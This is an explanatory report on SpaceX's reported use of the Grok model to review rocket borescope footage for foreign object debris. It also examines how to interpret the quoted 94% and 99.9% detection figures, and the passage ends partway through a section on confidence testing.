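# SpaceX's use of Grok to inspect rocket parts and find foreign objects

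## Foreign objects in rockets, and how they are looked for

In aerospace manufacturing, a foreign object is anything in or on the hardware that does not belong there, such as a metal chip, a rag or a loose fastener. The industry calls such objects foreign object debris, or FOD. Rockets are especially vulnerable because much of a rocket consists of tanks, tubes, valves and pumps that carry liquids at high pressure, and because nobody can remove an object from an engine in flight. Manufacturers try to keep foreign objects away from the hardware, then search for any that get in. To see inside closed spaces, they use a borescope, also called a videoscope, which is a small camera on a rod or flexible cable. In November 2026 Kiko Dontchev, SpaceX's vice president of launch, said the company had automated this search with Grok, an AI model that reviews the same borescope video as human inspectors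 do.

FOD can also stand for foreign object *damage*. The International Aerospace Quality Group (IAQG), an association of aerospace companies from the Americas, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, separates the two meanings with a lowercase "d". Its *Foreign Object Damage (FOD) Prevention Program Guidance Material* (2016) uses "FOd" for an object that has entered the product and could do harm, and "FOD" for the harm. In this report, FOD always means the debris.

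### How foreign objects get in, and what they do

Most foreign objects come from the work itself. Machining produces metal chips and shavings, some of which lodge in internal cavities where cleaning does not reach them. Welding throws off spatter, small drops of molten metal that harden on the inner wall of a tube and may break loose later. Assembly leaves behind dropped screws, clipped ends of safety wire and excess sealant. Tools also shed parts. IAQG shows a flexible socket whose screws back out after repeated use. The caps and plugs that protect openings from dirt become foreign objects if someone forgets to remove them. Food can get in too, and an IAQG photograph shows pieces of oatmeal on a turbine blade.

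SpaceX flies the first stages of its Falcon 9 rocket many times, and refurbishing them between flights brings back the same risks. Technicians could leave something behind whenever they open a line or replace a valve, and the flight itself may have shaken something loose.

The effect of a foreign object depends on where it ends up. A chip lying in the corner of a tank at the factory may move once the rocket vibrates and propellant starts to flow. It can block a narrow line, jam the moving part of a valve, or hold the valve slightly open so that it leaks when it should be shut. Even very small objects can cause problems. In one case that IAQG collected, a product leaked during its acceptance test because a seal contained what a laboratory identified as a single nylon fibre, probably from someone's clothing or lab coat.

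Foreign objects do more violent damage in a turbopump, the turbine-driven pump that forces propellant into a rocket engine's combustion chamber. Its rotor spins thousands of times a minute, very close to the parts around it, so a hard object that enters with the propellant strikes the blades or gets wedged in the gap. IAQG's examples include a pump that was destroyed when it took in screws nobody had accounted for.

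Foreign objects can also start fires in the many rockets that burn their fuel with liquid oxygen. Metals that are safe in air will burn in concentrated, high-pressure oxygen if something heats them. A foreign object can do this by hitting a wall at speed or by rubbing between two moving parts, and the fire can then burn the pump housing itself.

### Two launch failures

On 22 February 1990 an Ariane 4 rocket failed after lifting off from French Guiana with two communications satellites, Superbird-B and BS-2X. According to ESA's *Ariane 4 V36* (2026), the cause was a blocked water coolant pipe in one of the first stage's Viking engines.

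The blockage was a piece of cloth. The Space Review's *The cloth of doom* explains how it got there, quoting the inquiry through a later document. A boilermaker could not fit two pipes together as the plan showed, so he polished them a little. He was required to report this unplanned work to his superior, but it was Friday evening and nobody was around. He took the pipes apart and left his red cloth in one of them so that the colour would remind him on Monday. Over the weekend he fell ill. On Monday a colleague found that the two pipes now fitted easily, and joined them.

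From then on nobody could see the cloth from outside, and it got past all the later checks. In flight the engine lost power almost at once. The other seven engines swivelled as far as they could to hold the course, and then the rocket destroyed itself. It had cleared the launch tower by about three metres instead of the normal seven. Searchers later found the engine in the jungle and swamp near the launch site, with the cloth still inside and largely intact. The story of the Friday evening is second-hand and less certain than the blocked pipe, which ESA confirms. It is still useful to anyone who designs inspections, because the cloth was large and brightly coloured, and the man who put it there meant it to be seen. Such failures were rare. The Space Review counts only two failures of the lower stages in 144 flights of Ariane 1 to 4, including the one caused by the cloth.

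The second case is less clear. On 28 October 2014, an Antares rocket carrying about 2,300 kilograms of cargo to the International Space Station exploded just over 15 seconds into its flight from Virginia and fell back beside the launch pad. Nobody was hurt. NASA's *Orb–3 Accident Investigation Report Executive Summary* (2015) traces the failure to the liquid oxygen turbopump in one of the two main engines. The rotor shifted out of position, rotating parts rubbed against stationary ones, and the friction started a fire in the oxygen.

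The investigators could not determine why the rotor shifted. They named three credible causes, any of which could have been responsible, alone or in combination: a design that made the pump's bearings hard to manage, a machining defect in the bearing housing, and foreign objects in the pump. The team found titanium and silica debris in the engine and concluded that it had been there before the wreck hit the beach. They could not tell how much there had been, but the recovered parts showed little damage from particle impacts, which suggested the quantity was not large. NASA reported no clear forensic evidence that the debris had led to the failure, directly or indirectly. The team concluded only that the debris and the machining defect could have made a failure of that vulnerable design more likely, but it still recommended closer verification of engine cleanliness.

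Only the Ariane loss can be attributed to a foreign object with any confidence. The Antares loss shows how a fire and a crash can destroy so much evidence that investigators find debris in a wrecked pump but cannot tell whether it contributed to the failure. Debris is far easier to find on the ground, while the pump is intact.

### A manual borescope inspection

SpaceX's NDE Operations group inspects flight components and assemblies for the Starship rocket, according to the company's job advertisement *NDE Inspector (Starship)*. NDE stands for non-destructive evaluation, meaning tests that leave the part usable. Written instructions for borescope work differ by company and by part, but the steps generally follow the same order.

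Before an inspection, somebody cleans the area around the access point and counts the tools, caps and fasteners in use, because someone could drop something inside during the inspection. A technician then gains access through a port made for the purpose, the open end of a tube, or the hole where a sensor normally sits.

The inspector then chooses a probe thin enough to fit and long enough to reach, checks that the picture is sharp, and feeds the probe in slowly and carefully, because it can scratch a sealing surface or snag and lose a part. The operator can bend the tip of many borescopes, and some have cameras that face sideways instead of straight ahead.

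Inspecting every surface is difficult because the camera sees only a small patch at a time, lit by its own lamp. In a straight tube, the inspector can push the probe to the far end and draw it back gradually, turning the tip so that each view overlaps the last. Markings on the cable show the depth, and welds and branches serve as landmarks. A tank with internal baffles or a pump with curved passages has no such simple path, so the inspector has to work through a list of surfaces and keep track of which ones the camera has faced. A person or machine reviewing the video later cannot check surfaces the camera never faced.

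The next step is to review the video, live, from a recording, or both. SpaceX has given this step to Grok. Bare metal glares under a close lamp, and a stain, a water drop or the ripple of a weld can look much like a chip. An inspector who is still holding the probe can check by moving the lamp to see whether the shadow moves. Someone working only from the recording has to decide from the existing footage or ask for more. The reviewer also needs instructions that define how a harmless mark differs from a reportable object. Without them, two careful people can reach different verdicts on the same frame. Most of the footage shows clean metal.

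The inspector then records the part, its serial number, who inspected it and when. For anything suspicious, the inspector adds a still image and notes its depth and position around the tube. Some organisations have special forms for this. For example, a directive for NASA's Langley Research Center lists one for reporting foreign object incidents (NASA, 2025). If these records show the same kind of shaving in three valves, an engineer can check the machine that made them and the other valves it made.

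The last step is disposition, the decision to accept, clean, repair or scrap a flagged part. Technicians may be able to remove a loose chip with a small gripper, a magnet, suction or a flush of liquid, but they may have to take the assembly apart to free one that is wedged in place. After any removal, the inspector looks again, because the attempt may have broken the object or pushed it further in. Somebody then closes the opening and accounts for the tools a second time. An object that the inspection missed stays in the hardware, while a false alarm can lead people to open a clean assembly and risk contaminating it.

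### What the standards ask for

Industry standards require more than inspection. AS9100, the general quality standard for aerospace companies, calls for provisions to prevent, detect and remove foreign objects, according to Boeing's supplier page *Foreign Object Damage / Debris*. Boeing refers suppliers to two more specialised documents, AS9146 and NAS 412, for what a proper programme should contain.

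AS9146 is the one with obligations in it. IAQG developed it because the industry had plenty of advice on foreign objects but no set of requirements that a customer could write into a contract. It covers companies that design, build or maintain aviation, space and defence products, and the publisher's entry for SAE International's *Foreign Object Damage (FOD) Prevention Program* dates its most recent reaffirmation to September 2022. IAQG's guidance, which follows the ballot draft of March 2016, sets out what a company must do:

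- Management names a person with the authority to run the programme, assesses the risk, passes requirements on to suppliers, and keeps records of every lapse and every object found.
- Engineers consider at the design stage how foreign objects could get in, and how people would find and remove them. They plan the order of work to reduce the risk and identify the critical openings that need protection.
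- The company grades its work areas by risk and trains or escorts everyone who enters them, visitors included.
- Workers clean as they go, cover open parts, and account for consumables, hardware, personal belongings and tools. When something goes missing, they report it.
- Inspectors look for contamination and damage at appropriate steps or intervals.

Only the last item bears on borescopes, and it is very general. The draft requires a company to have inspection methods and to evaluate how well its whole programme works, but it sets no minimum share of foreign objects that an inspection has to find. It also does not specify whether a person or a machine should inspect. A company that wants to replace one with the other has to decide for itself what performance is good enough.

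NAS 412, published by the Aerospace Industries Association, the American trade body, has become less prescriptive over time. The scope of the 2013 edition, *Foreign Object Damage/ Foreign Object Debris (FOD) Prevention*, lists launch vehicles among the products covered and states that the document "establishes general practices". The current edition, *Foreign Object Damage (FOD) Prevention Guidance Document* (2023), only "suggests" them, though it still sets standard terms. When the association announced one revision, it listed new guidance on assessing the risk of non-standard work. The boilermaker's polishing that Friday evening was work of this kind.

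SpaceX's *Starship Engineer, FOD Control* (2026), a job advertisement from August, makes one engineer responsible for compliance with AS9146 across Starship production. Much of the job is preventing debris from being left in the vehicle, by designing out hidden cavities where it can lodge, tracking tools and making sure workers clean as they go. The engineer would also evaluate automated detection systems and millimetre-wave radar for the production line. SpaceX was therefore looking for machines to do some of the searching for debris at least three months before Dontchev spoke about Grok.

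### Grok

Grok is a multimodal AI model, which means it takes images or video as well as text. Elon Musk's company xAI created it, and SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought xAI in February 2026, according to Scientific American's *SpaceX’s AI pivot promises the stars. Could it cost NASA the moon?* The AI unit was then called SpaceXAI. On 4 October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, with "super intelligence" replacing "artificial intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) used the new name in December. The company promoted Grok 4.6, its August model, for visual work as well as coding, according to iClarified's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6, Matching GPT-5.6 Sol on AI Index* (2026). Its successor, Grok 4.7, came out on 21 September and was the current version in November. Deutscher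 (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, described it as the company's most capable language model to date. It is a general-purpose product on sale to anyone, and the same model also writes software and handles legal work.

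## What SpaceX's vice president of launch said

Dontchev, who has spent 16 years at SpaceX, described the new inspection in early November 2026 at UP.Summit, a Florida conference well attended by the space industry. *مسؤول بارز في «سبيس إكس» يؤكد التحول الجذري للشركة* (Mansour, 2026), an Arabic news report from 9 November, covers the talk. Dontchev told the audience that SpaceX had become an infrastructure company, building on the ground and in low Earth orbit, with the Moon and Mars to follow, and that its use of AI had been slow a year earlier but had sped up enormously in 2026, the year it bought xAI. Engineering jobs that once took hours or days now took seconds or minutes. The search for foreign objects was one of the jobs SpaceX had automated with Grok.

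*SpaceX уже доверила Grok контроль качества деталей* (Jin, 2026), a short article that the Russian technology site iXBT published on 10 November, gives percentages that Mansour does not. Jin reports that Dontchev said an inspector examines a tube with a borescope, and that SpaceX finds people do this about 94% "perfectly", while Grok manages 99.9% from the same video. Jin does not name the conference, but the speaker, subject and date all fit the Florida talk.

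Jin credits the story to Ars Technica, an American technology news site, and gives Dontchev's words in Russian translation. The translation probably preserved the numbers but may have changed the wording. This matters because "perfectly" is the only description of what SpaceX measured. "Perfectly" is not a standard measure of inspection, and the two percentages could mean several different things.

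Jin also does not say whether the people who scored 94% were watching recordings, as Grok was, or were the inspectors who held the probe. Holding the probe makes it easier to check a doubtful mark, but the inspector has to steer while watching the screen. Jin mentions that specialists used to analyse the results by hand, which suggests that review was separate from inspection, but those specialists may not be the people SpaceX tested.

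### Foreign objects, defects and Starlink terminals

Jin's headline goes further than Dontchev's statement. In English it reads roughly "SpaceX has already entrusted Grok with quality control of parts: AI detects defects with 99.9% accuracy". Dontchev, as quoted, spoke of foreign objects in a tube, but the headline refers to defects in parts. It also replaces "perfectly" with "accuracy", which in statistics means the share of all verdicts that are right.

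A defect is usually a fault in the part itself, such as a crack in a weld, a bubble in a casting or a hole in the wrong place. A part with a foreign object inside may be flawless once a technician takes the object out. Defects and foreign objects also call for different inspection methods. A borescope can show a crack that reaches the inner surface of a tube, but finding a bubble buried in the metal takes X-rays or ultrasound. Ordinary borescope video also doesn't show whether the tube's wall is thick enough. Even when a problem is visible on camera, success at finding one kind doesn't guarantee success at finding another. A loose metal chip has a shape and casts a shadow, while a fine crack may look like a scratch.

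The 99.9% score therefore applies to the search for foreign objects in borescope video. SpaceX may well use Grok for other kinds of quality control, but neither Jin nor Mansour reports a score for any of them.

Jin also writes that "similar" algorithms automate the visual inspection of equipment for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The equipment includes user terminals, the flat antennas that customers install to connect to the satellites. According to Jin, the system reduces the chance of missing a manufacturing defect and speeds up the inspection of finished products. Jin gives no percentage for this work and does not quote Dontchev on it. It is unclear from the word "similar" whether the software is Grok or a separate program built for the production line.

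Inspecting terminals is different from inspecting tubes. A factory makes many terminals to the same design, so it can put each one in the same position under the same light and compare it with thousands of others. Borescope video is not uniform in this way. The consequences of a mistake also differ, since SpaceX can simply replace a customer's faulty antenna. A good record on either task would therefore be little evidence of performance on the other.

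Jin ends with a remark from a company representative, presumably Dontchev, who said SpaceX had introduced the system so widely that every employee, including technicians and their leaders, had begun using it in their daily work. The representative added that this had levelled the playing field and helped people develop faster. "The system" here is probably Grok in general, since not every employee reviews borescope footage. A technician might ask it to explain a drawing or a fault code instead of waiting for an engineer. The remark is evidence that Grok is a familiar tool on the shop floor, but it doesn't show how well Grok finds foreign objects.

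### What SpaceX has not disclosed

The published accounts establish that a person still handles the borescope, that Grok reviews the resulting video, and that SpaceX has compared its performance with people's. They leave out most of what an engineer at another company would want to know before copying the method:

- Which version of Grok SpaceX used. Grok 4.7 was about six weeks old when Dontchev spoke, so the comparison may have involved an earlier model, or one that SpaceX has not released.
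- Whether Grok had special training. It may work from written instructions and a few example pictures, in which case any manufacturer could try the same thing with the product on sale. If SpaceX trained it further on its own borescope footage, others would need footage of their own.
- How many videos the comparison covered, and how many of them contained a foreign object. If each video counted once, a hundred videos could not have produced a score of 99.9%, because a single error would have brought it down to 99%.
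- How SpaceX established the right answers. It could have planted objects in clean tubes, or taken tubes apart after filming them. It could also have asked experienced inspectors to agree on a verdict, but then a chip that all of them overlooked would go down as clean metal, and Grok would lose marks for finding it.
- How often people and Grok raised false alarms. Neither percentage comes with a separate count of clean tubes that somebody or something flagged.
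- Who the people were. Their experience, the time they had for each video and whether one or two of them watched it would all affect the 94%.
- Which hardware Grok inspects, and since when. Dontchev mentioned a tube but, in the published accounts, no vehicle. It could belong to a rocket or to the pipework of a launch pad.
- Who makes the disposition. Grok might clear a tube with no human involved and send only suspicious footage to an inspector, or an inspector might confirm every verdict. "Automated" could describe either arrangement.

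The last item matters most for safety. If an inspector still watches every video, a foreign object reaches the hardware only when both the inspector and Grok miss it. If Grok clears tubes alone, a person may never check the footage, and the few objects Grok misses end up in the hardware. It is also unclear what happens when an inspector at the tube sees something that Grok does not.

A conference speaker wouldn't be expected to go through all this on stage, but SpaceX was also reporting on its own product, and a story about Grok outperforming rocket inspectors helps to sell it. Ars Technica's *The US space enterprise is desperately waiting for Starship* (2026) puts the value of xAI in the merger at $250 billion. SpaceX then raised roughly $75 billion by selling shares to the public in June, according to Hong's *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (2026). By August Musk was telling staff that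 AI revenue could overtake that of all SpaceX's other businesses combined as early as September.

That is a reason to want the details, but not to think the figures are wrong. Exaggerating how well a weak system works at a conference would bring SpaceX some publicity, but relying on that system for inspections would put its own rockets and its customers' satellites at risk.

### Training Grok on company data

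A plan that Musk announced three months before the conference could explain how Grok learned the job. In a video of a staff meeting that SpaceX posted on 11 August, he said the company would train Grok on the "sum total" of its information, including its employees' work. He said employees would be the "parents" of the AI, which would inherit their thoughts, ideas and beliefs, and he encouraged them to use the company's AI to help improve it. Hong notes that SpaceX has not fully explained which information it will include or how it will handle employees' data. The newsletter Tech Brew adds that it is unclear whether staff can opt out.

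Borescope records would be an obvious candidate for such training. A video of a tube is much more useful for training if it includes the inspector's verdict, and more useful still with a note of what a technician later found inside. SpaceX has presumably built up many such records over years of making and reusing rockets, and an outside AI company would struggle to obtain them. According to Tech Brew, data from people performing real tasks is in high demand because the leading models have already been trained on nearly everything in books and on the internet.

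Nobody at SpaceX has publicly connected the two, however. Musk was describing a plan, and neither account of the meeting mentions inspection footage. Grok may have been reviewing tubes before August without any of this training. Whether it had the training affects how to interpret the comparison with people. If SpaceX tested Grok on some of the videos used to train it, the score would partly reflect memory, and Grok might do less well on a tube it had never seen. The usual precaution is to set some videos aside before training and test only on those. SpaceX may have done so, but neither Jin nor Mansour mentions it.

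People were already moving between the rocket and AI sides of the business. In June, Jack Garabedian, an engineer at Starlink since 2021, took over the xAI team whose hundreds of experts train Grok in subjects from finance to science, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). The same month, Gibson's *SpaceX speeds AI push with strategic hires* (2026) cited an analysis by the research company GlobalData, which found that SpaceX was continuing to hire AI specialists and expanding its use of AI in engineering. Both reports show that SpaceX was putting people in place to adapt AI models to its own work, though neither mentions borescopes.

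### The jobs SpaceX still advertises

At least in Starship production, SpaceX wanted people to set the rules for inspections and deal with the results. Its most relevant job advertisement, which it first published on 6 August and updated on 1 September, is for a Starship engineer in charge of foreign object control. The engineer is to prevent debris, define what inspections must look for, write the work instructions, and train production workers and inspectors. When hardware fails to meet requirements, the engineer works with the quality, production and design teams to contain the problem, then looks for the cause.

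SpaceX prefers applicants who have already assessed or installed automated detection technology, but the advertisement does not mention Grok. In August, SpaceX may not yet have chosen a system for Starship production. Dontchev runs launch, a different part of the company, and SpaceX may have started using Grok there first. Or SpaceX may already have been using Grok to review the borescope video and wanted the engineer to look for debris where a borescope does not reach, which would explain why the advertisement also mentions radar and mechanical sweeping equipment.

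Two other advertisements are for inspectors. SpaceX's *CMM Inspector (Starship)* (2026), posted on 13 August, is for someone to measure parts. A CMM, or coordinate measuring machine, records the positions of points on a part so an inspector can compare its shape with the drawing. The inspector also visits suppliers, checks certificates and makes sure suppliers correct their mistakes. Reviewing borescope video would replace none of this work, so the advertisement neither supports nor contradicts what Dontchev said.

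SpaceX's *Launch Quality Inspector*, an undated job advertisement for Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, is more relevant. It describes inspectors as the "last line of defense" for mission success and specifies at least eight years' experience. They inspect structural and propulsion components during the work and at the end, record anything unusual, and process hardware that does not meet its specification. They also check that the work meets NASA's and other customers' requirements. Some of the propulsion inspections may well involve a borescope, although the advertisement does not mention one.

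Dontchev's statement and the advertisements together suggest that SpaceX has automated one step of a longer job. People still get the camera into the tube, measure parts, deal with rejected hardware and try to keep debris out. SpaceX's search for an inspector in its NDE group would also fit this.

But a job advertisement lists duties without showing how much time each takes. SpaceX could have stopped asking people to review borescope video and still need as many inspectors for other work, particularly while it is building more rockets. It could also be hiring fewer than it otherwise would have. The two dated advertisements above appeared about three months before Dontchev spoke, and companies often reuse old job descriptions. None of the three advertisements shows whether an inspector still watches the video after Grok has cleared it.

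## What 94% and 99.9% can mean

A reviewer checking a borescope video can correctly flag a foreign object, correctly clear a clean tube, miss an object, or raise a false alarm over something harmless, such as a stain. One percentage can't describe all four outcomes, so the meaning of SpaceX's 94% and 99.9% depends on which outcomes the company counted.

As a made-up example, suppose SpaceX films 10,000 tubes, one video each, and 100 of the tubes each contain one foreign object. An inspector reviews all the videos, finds 94 of the objects and wrongly flags 99 clean tubes.

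| | Tube contains an object | Tube is clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector flags the tube | 94 (hits) | 99 (false alarms) | 193 |
| Inspector clears the tube | 6 (misses) | 9,801 (correct clearances) | 9,807 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Four measures come from this table:

- Prevalence is the share of inspected tubes that really contain an object: 100 out of 10,000, or 1%.
- The hit rate is the share of objects that the inspector finds: 94 out of 100, or 94%.
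- The false alarm rate is the share of clean tubes that the inspector wrongly flags: 99 out of 9,900, or 1%.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: 94 plus 9,801 out of 10,000, or 98.95%.

The inspector could honestly report a score of 94% or of almost 99% for the same work. The second figure is higher because most of the tubes are clean and the inspector clears nearly all of them. As a formula:

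accuracy = prevalence × hit rate + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false alarm rate)

At a prevalence of 1%, the hit rate has a weight of only one hundredth in overall accuracy, although it determines how many objects stay in the rocket.

### If the percentages are hit rates

On this reading, people miss 6 of the 100 objects and Grok misses 0.1 on average. People therefore miss sixty times as many, even though both scores are near 100%. If SpaceX inspected 100,000 such tubes, people would leave about 60 objects inside and Grok would leave about one.

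A hit rate doesn't measure false alarms. A program that flagged every tube would find every object but be useless. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook on testing inspection methods, a hit-rate estimate is of little use if there are too many false alarms.

Companies can report both recall, another name for the hit rate, and precision, the share of alarms that are real. GE Aerospace and the borescope maker Waygate Technologies gave separate figures for each when they presented an AI tool for inspecting jet engine compressors in 2024. Cook (2024) reported in *Jet Engine Borescope Inspections Boosted with AI Assist* that recall rose by 33.6% and precision by 13.5% over an earlier model.

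### If they are accuracies

People would then give 600 wrong verdicts on the 10,000 videos, and Grok would give 10. The ratio is again sixty to one, but it now covers false alarms as well as missed objects. Only 100 tubes contain an object, so at least 500 of the people's 600 errors would have to be false alarms. Grok's 10 errors could all be false alarms, in which case it missed nothing, or all be missed objects, which would make its hit rate 90%. If Grok missed 10 objects while people found all 100 and raised 600 false alarms, people would have left the hardware cleaner despite their much lower score.

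A program that called every video clean without examining it would score 99% on this example. That doesn't suggest Grok does anything of the kind. It does show that nobody can interpret an accuracy without knowing how many of the test videos contained an object. For an accuracy A and a prevalence p, the lowest possible hit rate is 1 − (1 − A)/p, which gives these results for an accuracy of 99.9%:

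| Share of test videos with an object | Lowest hit rate Grok could have | Accuracy of calling every video clean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 50% |
| 10% | 99% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% |

If half the videos in SpaceX's test set contained an object, it hardly matters whether SpaceX reported accuracy or a hit rate, at least for Grok. Engineers have a practical reason to build such a set, because measuring how often a reviewer misses rare objects otherwise takes an enormous amount of footage. Accuracy is a poor guide only if SpaceX measured it on ordinary production videos, very few of which contain objects.

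### If they grade the whole job

"Perfectly" could also refer to how completely a reviewer inspected a tube. SpaceX might divide the review into checks, one for each weld, bend and branch, and calculate the share done properly. A reviewer who skipped 6 of 100 checks would then score 94%, even if the tube was clean.

SpaceX might instead count a review as correct only if it contains no mistakes. Suppose a video calls for 20 checks and a person gets each one right 99.7% of the time. The chance of getting all 20 right is 0.997²⁰, or about 94%. The person would still find an object at any one of those 20 places 99.7% of the time, far more often than the 94% suggests. To complete 99.9% of reviews without a mistake, Grok could make only about one error in 20,000 checks.

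The hit rate fits best in context, because Dontchev was talking about finding foreign objects, and doing that perfectly would mean finding all of them. Jin also ties the percentages to detecting foreign objects, but uses the Russian word *tochnost*, which can mean either accuracy or precision. Taken alone, "perfectly" also fits a grade for the whole inspection, but such a grade would be odd because Grok reviewed the video and had no part in steering the camera.

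Accuracy on production footage is a less likely meaning. It would mean that most of the people's errors were false alarms. That is possible, since harmless marks can look like chips, but it would be odd to describe that as people finding objects 94% perfectly. The hit rate is therefore the best interpretation, though Dontchev's wording is too loose to be certain.

### How many alarms are real

Someone has to investigate every tube that Grok flags, so SpaceX also needs to know how often an alarm is real. If Grok had a hit rate of 99.9% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would flag an average of 99.9 of the 100 objects in the 10,000 videos and 9.9 of the 9,900 clean tubes. About 91% of its alarms would be real.

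Now suppose only 10 of the 10,000 tubes contain an object. Grok would find almost all 10, but it would also flag about 10 of the 9,990 clean tubes, so only 50% of its alarms would be real. Grok is just as good at the task as before. There are simply fewer objects to find and slightly more clean tubes to flag by mistake. The general formula, with p for prevalence, H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, is:

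share of alarms that are real = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The Department of Defense gives a more extreme example, in which 30 of 10,000 parts are defective and the inspection is right 90% of the time on defective and sound parts alike. It flags 1,024 parts, of which only 27, less than 3%, are defective. The inspection is still worth doing, because only 3 of the 8,976 parts it passes are defective. Tossing a coin would pass 5,000 parts, 15 of them defective, a defect rate about nine times as high as among the parts that pass inspection.

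If Grok raised only 20 alarms in 10,000 tubes, SpaceX could easily tolerate half of them being false. But at a false alarm rate of 5%, Grok would flag about 500 clean tubes, and technicians might open many of them unnecessarily. Running Grok again on the same video would do little to separate real alarms from false ones, because a reflection that looked like a chip the first time would probably look like one again. Filming the tube from another angle would help more.

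These calculations assume that the hit rate stays the same as objects become rarer, which is doubtful for people.

They also count one verdict per video. A ten-minute video at 30 frames per second has 18,000 frames, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% *per frame* would produce about 18 false alarms in every clean tube. The Department of Defense describes the same problem with ultrasound images, where one false pixel in a thousand adds up to hundreds of false alarms in a single image. It advises recording one result for each flaw, however many pixels respond to it. The equivalent for borescope video is to record one result for each object and count false alarms per tube or per fixed length of tube.

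### Surfaces the camera missed

Neither a person nor Grok can find an object that is not in the video. If the camera covers 98% of a tube's inner surface, and objects are equally likely to lie anywhere on it, the whole inspection can find at most 98% of them. The hit rate for the whole inspection is the share of the surface on camera multiplied by the reviewer's hit rate:

- With people reviewing, 0.98 × 94% is about 92.1%, so the inspection misses 7.9 objects in 100.
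- With Grok reviewing, 0.98 × 99.9% is about 97.9%, so the inspection misses 2.1 objects in 100.

Grok's advantage shrinks from sixtyfold to less than fourfold, because nearly all the objects left in the hardware are in places that were never filmed. SpaceX would then gain more from filming more of the surface than from using a better reviewer. Filming another 1% of the surface would lead to about one more object found per 100, while a flawless reviewer would find only about 0.1 more.

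Real objects are not spread evenly. Chips can collect behind baffles and in dead ends, which are hard for a probe to reach, so the 2% of the surface it misses could hold far more than 2% of the objects. An experienced inspector who knows where debris settles can reduce the problem by filming those places first.

Coverage matters most in hardware with a complicated interior. GE Aerospace, for example, says video borescopes can cover only a limited part of a turbine. Footage quality also varies. Aviation Week's *New AI-Guided Engine Borescope Inspection Tool* includes a remark that inspectors struggle to capture consistent images and that results differ between inspections.

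Comparing reviewers on the same footage is fair, but it doesn't measure how well the person holding the probe filmed the tubes. If SpaceX counted every object in the tubes, including those outside the picture, Grok could have reached a hit rate of 99.9% only if the camera had captured at least 99.9% of them. If SpaceX counted only objects visible in the video, the score measures the review but not how much of the tubes the camera covered.

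### How aerospace engineers test an inspection method

A single hit rate also combines results for objects of different sizes. A reviewer is likely to find a red cloth more often than a nylon fibre, so the rate depends on how many of each are in the test.

Engineers who inspect metal for cracks deal with this by estimating a probability of detection, the chance of finding a flaw of a given size. They prepare specimens with flaws of known sizes, mix in places without flaws, and have inspectors examine them all. If the inspection gives only a yes or no, they record each flaw as a hit or a miss and fit a curve to the results. One common form is:

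ln(POD / (1 − POD)) = b₀ + b₁ × flaw size

POD is the probability of detection, and b₀ and b₁ are numbers chosen to fit the data. The curve starts near zero for tiny flaws, climbs steeply, and levels off near 100% for large ones. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023) describes how to do this kind of analysis.

Engineers use the curve to find a₉₀, the flaw size that inspectors detect 90% of the time. Because a limited test gives only an estimate, they also calculate a more cautious size, a₉₀/₉₅. If they repeated the experiment many times, a₉₀/₉₅ would exceed the true a₉₀ in 95% of the repeats. According to the Department of Defense, the aim is to learn the largest crack an inspection can miss, which matters more for safety than the smallest crack it can find.

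Its handbook, MIL-HDBK-1823A, covers parts of aircraft, ground vehicles, jet engines and rockets. It is guidance and cannot bind a contractor, but Parker, Koshti and colleagues call it the industry's standard of practice in *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation* (2022). NASA sets binding requirements for its own hardware in NASA-STD-5009, whose current edition is *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture-Critical Metallic Components* (2023). A part is fracture-critical if its breaking could cause a catastrophe.

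NASA uses the results to work out how long a part will last. As Parker and colleagues explain, the standard lists the largest flaw that most qualified inspectors might miss with each common inspection method. Engineers assume the part has a flaw of that size in the worst place and orientation, then calculate whether the part will survive its working life. The design therefore allows for the smaller cracks that inspectors overlook.

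Engineers cannot do the same for a loose metal chip, which may sit harmlessly in a corner or travel into a valve. The two standards cover flaws in the material, such as cracks, deep scratches and inclusions (bits of foreign matter trapped in the metal). They don't set a passing score for finding a rag in a tube. NASA's list of standard methods, as Parker and colleagues describe the 2019 edition, consists of penetrant dye, X-rays, ultrasound, eddy currents and magnetic particles, and does not include borescope video.

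SpaceX could still borrow the method of testing. The Department of Defense allows its use with other kinds of inspection if they produce a signal or a yes-or-no answer and someone defines "size" clearly. For a metal chip, that might be its length, though its brightness against the wall behind it could matter just as much. Several of the handbook's recommendations would also make a comparison between Grok and people more informative:

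- Use at least 60 places with a flaw when the answer is yes or no, preferably 120, and at least three times as many places without one.
- Choose inspectors at random from everyone qualified to do the job, because testing only the best would overstate how well people do.
- Keep the specimens unfamiliar to the inspectors and to the inspection system. For Grok, this would rule out any video used in its training.
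- Use the same software, settings and thresholds as in production, and do not tune them to the test.
- Include enough small flaws. Test designers tend to use too many large ones, which are easier to make but which everybody finds.

The last recommendation can make scores look surprisingly low. In its account of an ultrasound experiment, the department expects an inspection to miss about a third of the flaws, because the hits and misses near the limit of detection determine the curve. People's 94% suggests that most of the objects in SpaceX's footage were easier to find than those flaws. Using such objects would be reasonable if they were typical of the debris in SpaceX's tubes, but it wouldn't show how small an object Grok can find.

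### How many finds it takes to show 99.9%

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of a very high hit rate. Aerospace engineers often use the rule that finding 29 out of 29 flaws in an inspection test shows a hit rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence.

The rule limits the chance that an inspection passes by luck. Suppose the true hit rate is exactly 90%, the flaws are of similar size, and finding one does not affect the chance of finding another. The chance of finding two in a row is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance of finding *n* in a row is 0.9ⁿ. That is 5.2% for 28 flaws and 4.7% for 29. An inspection with a hit rate of 90% or lower would therefore find all 29 less than 5% of the time, a risk engineers accept.

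For any other hit rate H, the number of finds needed without a miss is ln(0.05) / ln(H), rounded up:

| Hit rate to show with 95% confidence | Finds needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 94% | 49 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

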